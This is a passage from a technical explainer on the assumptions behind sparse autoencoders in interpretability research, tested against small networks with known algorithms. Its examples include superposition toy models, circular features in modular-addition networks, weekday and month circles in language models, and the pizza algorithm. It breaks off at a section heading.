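# What fully understood small networks show about the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders

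## What a sparse dictionary assumes and how small networks can test it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It describes each state as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large dictionary that it learned during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, use SAEs to look for the concepts a language model uses. They can't easily check whether the dictionary matches those concepts, because nobody knows the right answer for a large model, but it is known for some small networks.

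### Activations, features and directions

A network processes its input in layers, and the result at each layer is a list of numbers called an activation. A list of n numbers can be treated as a vector, an arrow in n-dimensional space, so an activation has a length and a direction. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer reads from one running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it.

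Interpreting an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If the network represents Korean text specifically, it does so with a combination of neurons.

"Feature" here means a variable that the network represents and uses, such as whether the text is Korean. The word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively adopted one. They objected to the broadest, any function of the input, because it makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat".

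The same paper popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If features 1 and 2 have directions d₁ and d₂ and are present with strengths f₁ and f₂, the activation is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear, so each strength may depend on the input in a complicated way.

The hypothesis has a weak form, that some of the features a network uses are directions, and a strong form, that all of them are. Using an SAE to find a few useful directions requires only the weak form, but treating its dictionary as a complete inventory of what the model represents requires something close to the strong form. One counterexample refutes the strong form, but Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that hardly anything could refute the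 weak form, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the features the claim covers. They prefer to test one feature at a time, specifying the model, layer and data.

A transformer trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of features matters. Researchers tried to read the board from its activations with linear probes, which are classifiers that score an activation along a direction. Lee and colleagues report that probes for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which looked like evidence against linear representation. Then the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained probes for "my stone" against "the opponent's stone", and accuracy rose to 99 per cent. These features make sense for a model that plays both colours. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, had predicted that some other set of features would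 turn out to be linear, so the result is a real success for the linear representation hypothesis. But it also shows how easily one can rescue the hypothesis by redefining the features after a failure, so a clean test needs a network whose features are known independently.

### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more features than that by letting their directions overlap. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

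- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. This gives 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. The −0.5s are interference, a false signal caused by the overlap between directions. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, removes the interference and gives the correct reading, (1, 0, 0).

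Superposition works when features are rarely active together. If features 1 and 2 both occur at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the same procedure gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both features come out at half their strength. If all three occur at strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so the procedure recovers none of them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce this arrangement. Their toy network receives a vector x of made-up features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x to a shorter vector h = Wx, then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is the transpose of W and b is a learned bias. The training loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to it.

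With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network stores depends on S, the probability that a feature is zero. When the features are dense (rarely zero), the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80 per cent of the time, it stores four as two pairs of opposite directions and drops the fifth. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

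The pattern arises because storing another feature lowers the error on that feature, but its overlap with neighbouring features raises the error on them. Without the ReLU, the error from overlap always outweighs the reduction, so the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. When a single feature is active, the ReLU removes the error from negative interference, as in the triangle above. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and interfere positively, by about 0.31, which a negative bias can push below zero.

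With two features and one dimension, the network can keep one feature and ignore the other, or store them as +1 and −1 and fail to recover inputs where both occur. The best choice switches abruptly between these strategies as the features' sparsity and relative importance vary. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

### The autoencoder

If a network does store features this way, its activations are sums of a few directions from an unknown list, and the task is to find the list. An SAE attempts this with two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a code, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero:

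fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Each entry fᵢ is a latent, with its own encoder weights wᵢ and bias cᵢ. People often call latents "features", which assumes the very thing in question. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions dᵢ, each of length 1, plus the shared bias b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to lower a loss with two terms:

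loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. In the TopK variant, the encoder keeps only the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons.

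The triangle's three directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, can serve as the dictionary of a tiny SAE. Let the encoder weights equal these directions, set all biases to zero, and take λ = 0.1. For the activation (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU turns them into the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0). The reconstruction error is zero, so the loss is just the sparsity penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

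But the code (3, 1, 1) also rebuilds (2, 0) perfectly, because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so adding the same amount to all three latents leaves the sum unchanged. Its loss is 0.5. Since both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) observes that, in general, many codes rebuild the same activation when the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, and that the code means something only if the encoder selects among them consistently.

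The encoder is deliberately weak. Finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally intractable in general. Stronger approximate methods exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they could extract features the network itself cannot access. An encoder built like one of the network's own layers better matches what the network can extract.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) examines how many dimensions are needed to store m features when up to k are active at once. A number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if any decoding procedure is allowed, but the number grows roughly with k² if each feature has to be readable by a single dot product. The paper also shows that adding a bias and an activation function to the dot product, as an SAE's encoder does, does not help much. So doubling the number of simultaneously active features roughly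 quadruples the number of dimensions needed to keep them all readable, both for an SAE and for any network layer that reads features in the same way.

### Five assumptions

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists the premises that motivate SAEs: the network computes features, each feature is one direction, features combine by addition, and few are active at once. Two more premises usually stay implicit, that one dictionary serves the whole network at the point being studied and that training finds this dictionary. Each premise can fail without the others, so it is useful to ask what evidence would count against each one.

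The one-direction assumption is that each feature is a single direction and its strength is the length along that direction. A feature would count against this assumption if it had two or more dimensions and no rotation could split it into parts that are independent or never occur together. Networks that add numbers on a clock face have irreducible features like this, which are circular. Two variables that share a direction would also count against the assumption. Elhage and colleagues describe a scheme that packs two numbers into one, much as 0.74 can hold a 7 in its first decimal place and a 4 in its second, but they doubted that large models do this widely.

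Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separates "features are one-dimensional" from "features add and scale", and thinks most interpretability work could adapt with little change if the first were false but the second held. That seems right for the field in general, but the failure matters more for SAEs, because an SAE represents features only as single directions and needs many of them to cover a circle.

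The sum assumption says that an activation is the sum of what its active features contribute. This is the "add" half of Olah's distinction, and he thinks the field would have to start over without it. We can test the assumption by comparing how the activation changes when feature A is added alone and when it is added with B already active. If the assumption is true, both changes are the same vector. If they differ, either the assumption is false or "A together with B" is a separate feature, and only someone who knows the network's algorithm can tell which.

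A network whose known features are mostly non-zero on most inputs would be evidence against the sparsity assumption. A sparse SAE code is not evidence for it, because training forces the code to be sparse whatever the network does, and a large enough dictionary can always make it so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that, in the limit, such a dictionary assigns one latent to every data point. Similarly, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning splits up hierarchies of concepts regardless of the network, so a split hierarchy in an SAE is not evidence about the network.

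*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) states the single-dictionary assumption as part of a strong linear hypothesis, which says that each location in the model has one set of vectors from which every activation there can be built. But suppose one circuit reads the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the two-dimensional activation above, while another checks for d₁, d₂ and d₃. The first circuit reads (−0.5, 0.87) as two quantities, and the second reads it as feature 2 at strength 1. Each description accounts for the whole vector, so a dictionary containing both sets of directions has to divide the vector between them, and its latents no longer equal the numbers the circuits use. Interventions showing that two parts of a network read the same activation in such incompatible ways would refute the assumption, even if every feature is a direction.

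The recovery assumption, which is about the SAE rather than the network, is that training will find the true features if they exist and meet the assumptions above. This can fail in the triangle. Suppose features are either off or at strength 1, and features 1 and 2 sometimes occur together. The correct code for the pair, (1, 1, 0), has a sparsity penalty of 0.2. A fourth latent that points along (0.5, 0.87), where the pair lands, can reconstruct the pair alone with a penalty of 0.1. An encoder that doubles every dot product and subtracts 1 produces this code without error, and also handles each feature correctly when it occurs alone. The SAE with the lower loss therefore has a latent for "1 and 2 together", and its latents for 1 and for 2 stay at zero when both features are present.

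*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that relies on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A mismatch between the latents and the true features counts against recovery only if those features are sparse directions that add.

### Three kinds of known case

The cleanest way to test recovery is to train an SAE on synthetic data instead of a network's activations. A researcher picks some directions, decides how often each feature occurs and with which others, adds up the active ones, and trains an SAE on the results. Every other assumption then holds by construction, so any mismatch between the planted and learned features comes from the SAE. Results have been mixed. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge recovered their planted features almost exactly, but *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports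 that simple correlations between features are enough to impair recovery. The researcher can also plant features that deliberately break an assumption. For example, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) lets each feature occupy a subspace of any dimension, and trains SAEs on points from a circle. Tests on planted data cannot show whether any trained network represents features in the planted way, and a success holds only for the frequencies and correlations the researcher chose.

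In a trained toy network with known input features, training determines how the features are laid out, rather than the researcher. The standard example is the network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.), which shows that gradient descent can produce superposition. It is weaker evidence for the other assumptions. The researchers made the inputs sparse, so the network cannot support the sparsity assumption. They also trained it to reproduce every feature separately, which rewards keeping features separable in a way that a language model's training may not. The paper says it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

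Knowing what went into a network also doesn't tell us what the network uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical network that receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve but treats them as unrelated. Its activations trace the curve anyway. An SAE trained on those activations would describe the curve in detail, but none of that detail would be a feature the network uses.

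Closing that gap requires a trained network whose algorithm researchers have worked out and then checked. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature can be read from an activation from the claim that later layers use it, and a probe supports only the first. To test the second, researchers usually intervene by changing the activation along the supposed feature and seeing whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Nanda edited the Othello model's representation of the board along the probe's directions, and the model then played moves that were legal on the edited board. In very small networks, researchers can sometimes replace the experiment with a proof that derives the behaviour from the weights for every possible input.

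Networks of this kind can test all the assumptions about representation, because the true variables come from the algorithm and not from the SAE. A single network is enough to refute a claim about all networks, but it can't show how common the failure is. The sample is also biased, because people can fully work out a network mostly when its task has a simple mathematical structure, as modular addition does. Such tasks may favour circles and other regular shapes that are rarer in language. An intervention is also evidence only about the variables it changes, so a network that passes may still hold others that nobody thought to look for.

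## Circular features in networks that add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Small networks learn to do it by placing numbers on circles. Researchers have traced this algorithm through the weights and checked it with interventions. Each feature it uses needs two dimensions.

### Adding by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers c. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs while failing on the rest, and only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. Researchers call this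 late jump grokking. A lookup table can't answer pairs it has never seen, so the network must have learned a method, which works like this:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. Going from a to a + 1 rotates the point by k/113 of a full turn.
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b. They use the identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
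3. The output weights give each candidate c the score cos w(a+b−c), which equals cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

A full turn leaves a cosine unchanged, so the wrapping around takes care of itself.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1 each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The angles add to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. The candidates then score as follows:

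| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Frequency 2 puts different candidates next to the right answer, so when the two scores are added, the right answer leads by 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113. With any single frequency, some wrong answer is just 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores only 0.0015 lower. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the closest wrong one about 2.6.

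### The evidence for the algorithm

The periodic structure is easy to see in the weights. The embedding has appreciable size at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network uses five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The map from the network's 512 neurons to the answer scores also has the form that step 3 requires, because ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. When Nanda and colleagues read the neurons along these directions, they got cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance explained. Most neurons work at a single frequency.

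Interventions show that the network also relies on this structure. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing only the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss.

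This settles what the network represents and reads out. How the neurons multiply cosines together in step 2 is still partly unclear, and nobody has isolated that computation in the weights. Some transformers trained on the same task use a different method, the "pizza" algorithm, which also starts by representing the inputs on circles.

### How many circles a network uses

Measurements by Manir and Rupa (2026) suggest that transformers use fewer circles than simpler networks do. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, they trained a one-layer transformer and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of neuron layers without attention, to add modulo 97. They measured how much of the embedding's total energy (its summed squared size) lay in its five strongest frequencies. The share was 98.5 per cent in the transformer and about 75 per cent in both MLPs. All three embeddings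 are concentrated, since an even spread over all frequencies would give about 10 per cent.

The exact numbers are tentative, since they come from one training run per network. The transformer's top five also include frequency 0, which is a constant offset, so at most four of them are circles. And a frequency can have energy in the embedding without the network using it, as the sixth frequency in Nanda's network shows. But the difference fits the earlier finding in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that one-layer MLPs learned about n/2 frequencies for modulus n, which is all of them, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer.

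Recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update an internal state, also use a few circles. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) found six frequencies in a network trained to add modulo 113. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. When they were removed cumulatively, accuracy was 100 per cent after two, 87.3 after three, 28.3 after four and 0.9, which is chance, after all six. Deleting each circle separately and measuring only accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest that the network needed none of them.

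Whether a network looks concentrated also depends on the coordinates we use to describe it. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applied a version of the Fourier transform suited to multiplication and found only a few. This version works by writing each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which the network places on a clock face.

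These networks use only a few frequencies, but every number has a position on every circle, so the sparsity assumption still fails. This is partly because every input is an addition problem. In a language model, a circle for weekdays would be inactive on most text.

### Why a circle does not reduce to single directions

We can describe any point in a plane with two numbers, so someone could insist that a circle is just two one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for when that description is legitimate. Take a feature with several dimensions and look at the distribution of its values when it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b that satisfy at least one of two conditions:

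- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example.
- The distribution is a mixture of two pieces that don't overlap, and in one of them b is always zero while a varies. This covers features that never occur together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

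A circle with points spread evenly around it meets this definition. Rotating the axes does not change the circle, so checking one pair of axes is enough. The coordinates are not independent, because y must be 0 when x is 1 but must be 1 or −1 when x is 0. The distribution is not a mixture either, since that would require a noticeable share of the points to lie on one straight line. A line crosses a circle at two points at most, and two points have zero probability in a continuous distribution.

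Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores. The first is the least information the two parts give about each other across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band.

The test examines the statistics of features rather than how the network uses them, as the paper that proposes it acknowledges. In the addition network, a number's position on one circle identifies the number, and so fixes its position on the other four. The five circles are therefore never independent, and none is ever inactive, so the test does not separate them, even though most of the network's neurons work on one frequency at a time. The test can show that a single direction is too small a unit, but it may not identify the unit the network uses.

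### What an autoencoder does with a circle

Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial circles. With two latents and points from a single circle, the SAE had to use both latents on every point, along with a bias that shifted the result back to the centre. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active on any one point. They concluded that there is no natural choice of directions in this case. The circle's symmetry explains why, since rotating the whole dictionary by any angle gives one that works equally well.

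They then put two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, drew each point from one circle or the other, and trained an SAE with 64 latents. Nearly every latent in use lay in one plane or the other. When they grouped the latents by the angles between their directions, the two groups matched the planes exactly, and each group's reconstructions traced its circle almost perfectly. The SAE had recovered the planes, but no individual latent corresponded to a feature.

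This was an easy version of the problem because the researchers set the grouping method to find two groups, the planes were perpendicular, and no point involved both circles, whereas every input to the addition network involves all of its circles.

Some arithmetic shows why an SAE keeps dividing a circle for as long as it has latents to spare. Suppose m latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and only one may be active at a time. For a point at an angle t from the nearest latent, the best strength is cos t, and the squared error that remains is sin² t. The worst case is a point halfway between two latents, where t = π/m, so the worst squared error is sin²(π/m). Averaging over the circle gives the last column of this table:

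| Latents on the circle | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 24 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 64 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Once m is fairly large, doubling it cuts the error to about a quarter. The error never reaches zero, so adding a latent always reduces it, and there is no correct number of latents.

Allowing two active latents doesn't change this. Two neighbours can reconstruct any point between them exactly, but halfway between them their strengths add up to 1/cos(π/m) for m latents. That is 1.41 for four latents, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24, whereas a single latent pointing in that direction needs a strength of only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore also favours more latents. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, would describe the plane most compactly, but the training loss pushes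 the SAE away from that solution.

A real SAE has a limited number of latents to divide between the circle and everything else it represents, so how many of them tile the circle depends on the rest of the data. Research on how SAEs scale with curved features examines this question.

### Weekdays and months in language models

Engels and colleagues used the same grouping method to look for circles in language models. In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by hand. They found three circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In one layer of Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters and found only the days and the months.

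The search found few such features, and the researchers weren't sure whether they are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, whether the clustering missed them, or whether people failed to recognise them. The search shows that language models contain some circular features, but it provides little evidence about how common irreducible features are. It may well undercount them, because people recognise a circle most easily when they already know the order of its points.

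To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143 correctly. They then moved the starting day's activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The circle therefore carries nearly all the information about the starting day that these models use for the task.

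GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to add on it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation for the circles. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers proved that a simple word-embedding model, which learns only from such counts, will then place the months on a closed loop of sines and cosines, and they found these loops in real embeddings. The loops remained even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a sphere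 for objects in the night sky. The shape of a representation alone is thus weak evidence that a model computes with it, so that claim has to rest on the interventions.

It is unclear whether the weekday circle is continuous. Olah, writing for Anthropic, suggested that a multidimensional feature is the more natural description if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something like this in Mistral, where "very early" on a day shifted the activation for that day towards the previous day and "very late" shifted it towards the next.

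*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and came to the opposite conclusion. Clock times moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The model represented the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle. Pushing the activation around the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing it along the direction that separates late from early shifted the prediction by one or two hours.

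They also moved an early-layer activation around the ring in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers and the output. The effect was small near each weekday and large in between. Weekdays in ordinary web text fell into seven clusters with empty gaps between them, so the model seems to have seven states arranged in a circle.

The tiling arithmetic assumes points all the way around the circle. If the days instead form seven tight clusters, seven latents can cover them, and seven is a sensible number to stop at. A latent for Tuesday would then be a fair description of one of the model's states, but it would still leave out the order of the days, which is needed to answer the weekday questions.

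### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. It describes the activation for a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix. The period of 10 tracks the last digit, and the period of 2 tracks whether the number is even. The period of 2 needs only one direction, because its sine is zero for every whole number, so this description combines features that fit the one-direction assumption with others that don't.

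To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J, one of the three models, on a problem with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's activation with the one the helix predicts for the right number, which raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Using the right number's true activation raised it by 8.34. An approximation from the nine directions that best capture the activation's variance raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in the number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the line and circles for addition.

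The helix did worse than those nine variance-based directions on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so number representations probably contain more than the nine quantities. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models add by rotating, as Nanda's network does. They found layers that turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, but they did not find the exact mechanism. The evidence was weaker for Llama than for the other two models.

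### A circle still lies in a linear subspace

Circular features are compatible with the sum assumption. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, and a model can add a point on the circle to whatever else the activation contains. Olah made this point in reply to Engels and colleagues, who agree. By "not one-dimensionally linear" they mean only that the subspace has more than one dimension. In their amended version of superposition, an activation is still a sum of sparse features, but each feature may occupy its own small subspace instead of a single direction.

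Olah describes a circular feature as a continuous collection of rays. Each ray runs from the origin through one point on the circle and has a fixed meaning, and activations lie farther along it when the feature is stronger. A linear probe for Tuesday works because Tuesday has a ray. An SAE's dictionary, however, can contain only a finite set of rays, and a continuous circle provides no reason to choose one ray over another.

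The addition network's output weights read cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) with ordinary dot products, so a linear method can extract everything those weights use. But the assumption that the dictionary should have one entry per feature fails.

### Recovering the frequencies from the weights

SAEs are trained only on activations. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tests a method that also uses the weights. The empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similarly the network's outputs on two inputs would respond to small changes in the weights. Computing this for every pair of inputs gives a matrix. Its leading eigenvectors are the strongest patterns in the matrix, and each assigns a number to every input, as a feature does.

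Lin tested the kernel on networks that add modulo 29. An MLP with a known solution uses all 14 frequencies, so it has 28 cosines and sines for each of a, b, a + b and a − b. The kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. The first 56 eigenvectors matched the cosines and sines for a and b, with an overlap of 27.5 out of 28 for a. The next 56 matched those for the sum and the difference, with an overlap of 26.5 out of 28 for the sum. Random directions scored about 1.8. In a transformer that used only two frequencies, the leading eigenvectors at various layers matched the expected cosines and sines with overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4.

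The method assumes neither sparsity nor one direction per feature, and it found the right subspaces in two networks that use different numbers of circles. But like clustering, it recovers a space rather than a list of separate features. The first block in the MLP existed before training because of how the inputs are encoded, so only the second reflects something the network learned. Lin notes that the results are correlational, since she did not intervene on the eigenvectors. In a small language model, the eigenvectors matched grammatical categories better than the main directions of variance did, but she did not compare them with an SAE.

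### Reading a single latent

Suppose an SAE covers the frequency-14 circle of Nanda's network with 24 latents. Numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on this circle, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full turn of 113. A latent centred on 40 would therefore be active on 24, 32, 40, 48 and 56. Anyone looking at those examples would label it "multiples of eight", which fits all five, but the network does not represent that concept. The next latent might be active on 64, 72, 80, 88 and 96, which would seem to confirm the label, but a later one might be active on 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39, none of which is a multiple of eight.

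The training loss might not favour that dictionary. Every number has a position on all five circles, so if each circle has radius 1, the embedding vector has length √5, or about 2.24. A dictionary with one latent per number can reconstruct each vector exactly, using a single active latent of that strength. Describing the five circles separately takes five active latents with a total strength of about 5, and leaves some error. With 113 latents available, a lookup table therefore does better on both terms of the loss. Each latent would have a clear meaning, such as "this is 37", but none would show how the network adds. The circles would appear only in the angles between the dictionary's directions.

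A latent's activation is also ambiguous. On a circle covered by eight latents, an activation of 0.92 could come from a point of strength 0.92 directly in line with the latent, or from a full-strength point 22.5 degrees away. The activation depends on both how strongly the feature is present and what its value is, and we need the neighbouring latents to tell these apart.

Groups of latents work better. Engels and colleagues repeated their weekday intervention in Mistral using the plane they had found by clustering latents. They measured the original answer's score minus the target answer's, so a negative result means the intervention worked. At layer 8, where the SAE was trained, the clustered plane gave −2.01, and a circle fitted directly to the weekday questions gave −2.58. When they applied both to layer 6, the clustered plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted circle had no effect. The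 cluster had captured something about the model that a fit to one set of questions missed. But the researchers had to look through about 2,000 clusters by eye to find it, and they already knew the order of the feature they were looking for.

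## Networks that add by spreading an integral over their neurons

The rotation algorithm doesn't fully explain how a layer of neurons turns the points for a and b into the point for a + b. Researchers have since worked out this step in a closely related kind of network, where each neuron contributes one term to a sum that approximates an integral, and no neuron stands for a concept.

### Averaging instead of rotating

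Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In some of them they fixed the attention layer so that it always gave both input numbers equal weight. Such a network can only add the two embeddings together before passing them to its ReLU neurons. It still places each number on circles, with a at (cos wa, sin wa), but it then follows what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm:

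1. The network averages the points for a and b, which gives the midpoint between them.
2. The ReLU layer doubles the midpoint's angle and keeps its distance from the centre.
3. The output weights score each candidate c by how closely its angle, wc, matches the doubled angle.

Standard identities for adding two cosines or two sines give the midpoint:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

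Its angle is half of w(a+b), so doubling the angle gives the position of the sum. The score for c is then

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The first part is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 1 when a = b and falls to 0 when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. It needs the absolute value because a negative cosine shifts the midpoint's angle by half a turn, and doubling the angle makes that a full turn, so the sign has no effect on the result. The second part is the score from the rotation, or "clock", algorithm.

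The sums 5 + 4, 3 + 6 and 0 + 2 all equal 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the midpoint for 5 + 4 lies at 231.4 degrees, 0.90 from the centre. The midpoint for 3 + 6 lies at the same angle but only 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint for 0 + 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees and 0.62 from the centre. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The lines for the seven answers divide the disc into slices, which give the algorithm its name.

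The method works poorly for pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on a circle, because their midpoints almost coincide whatever the answer is. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent. With one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

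This account covers only some of the networks that learn the task. About a third of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues leave the algorithms of these networks for future work.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

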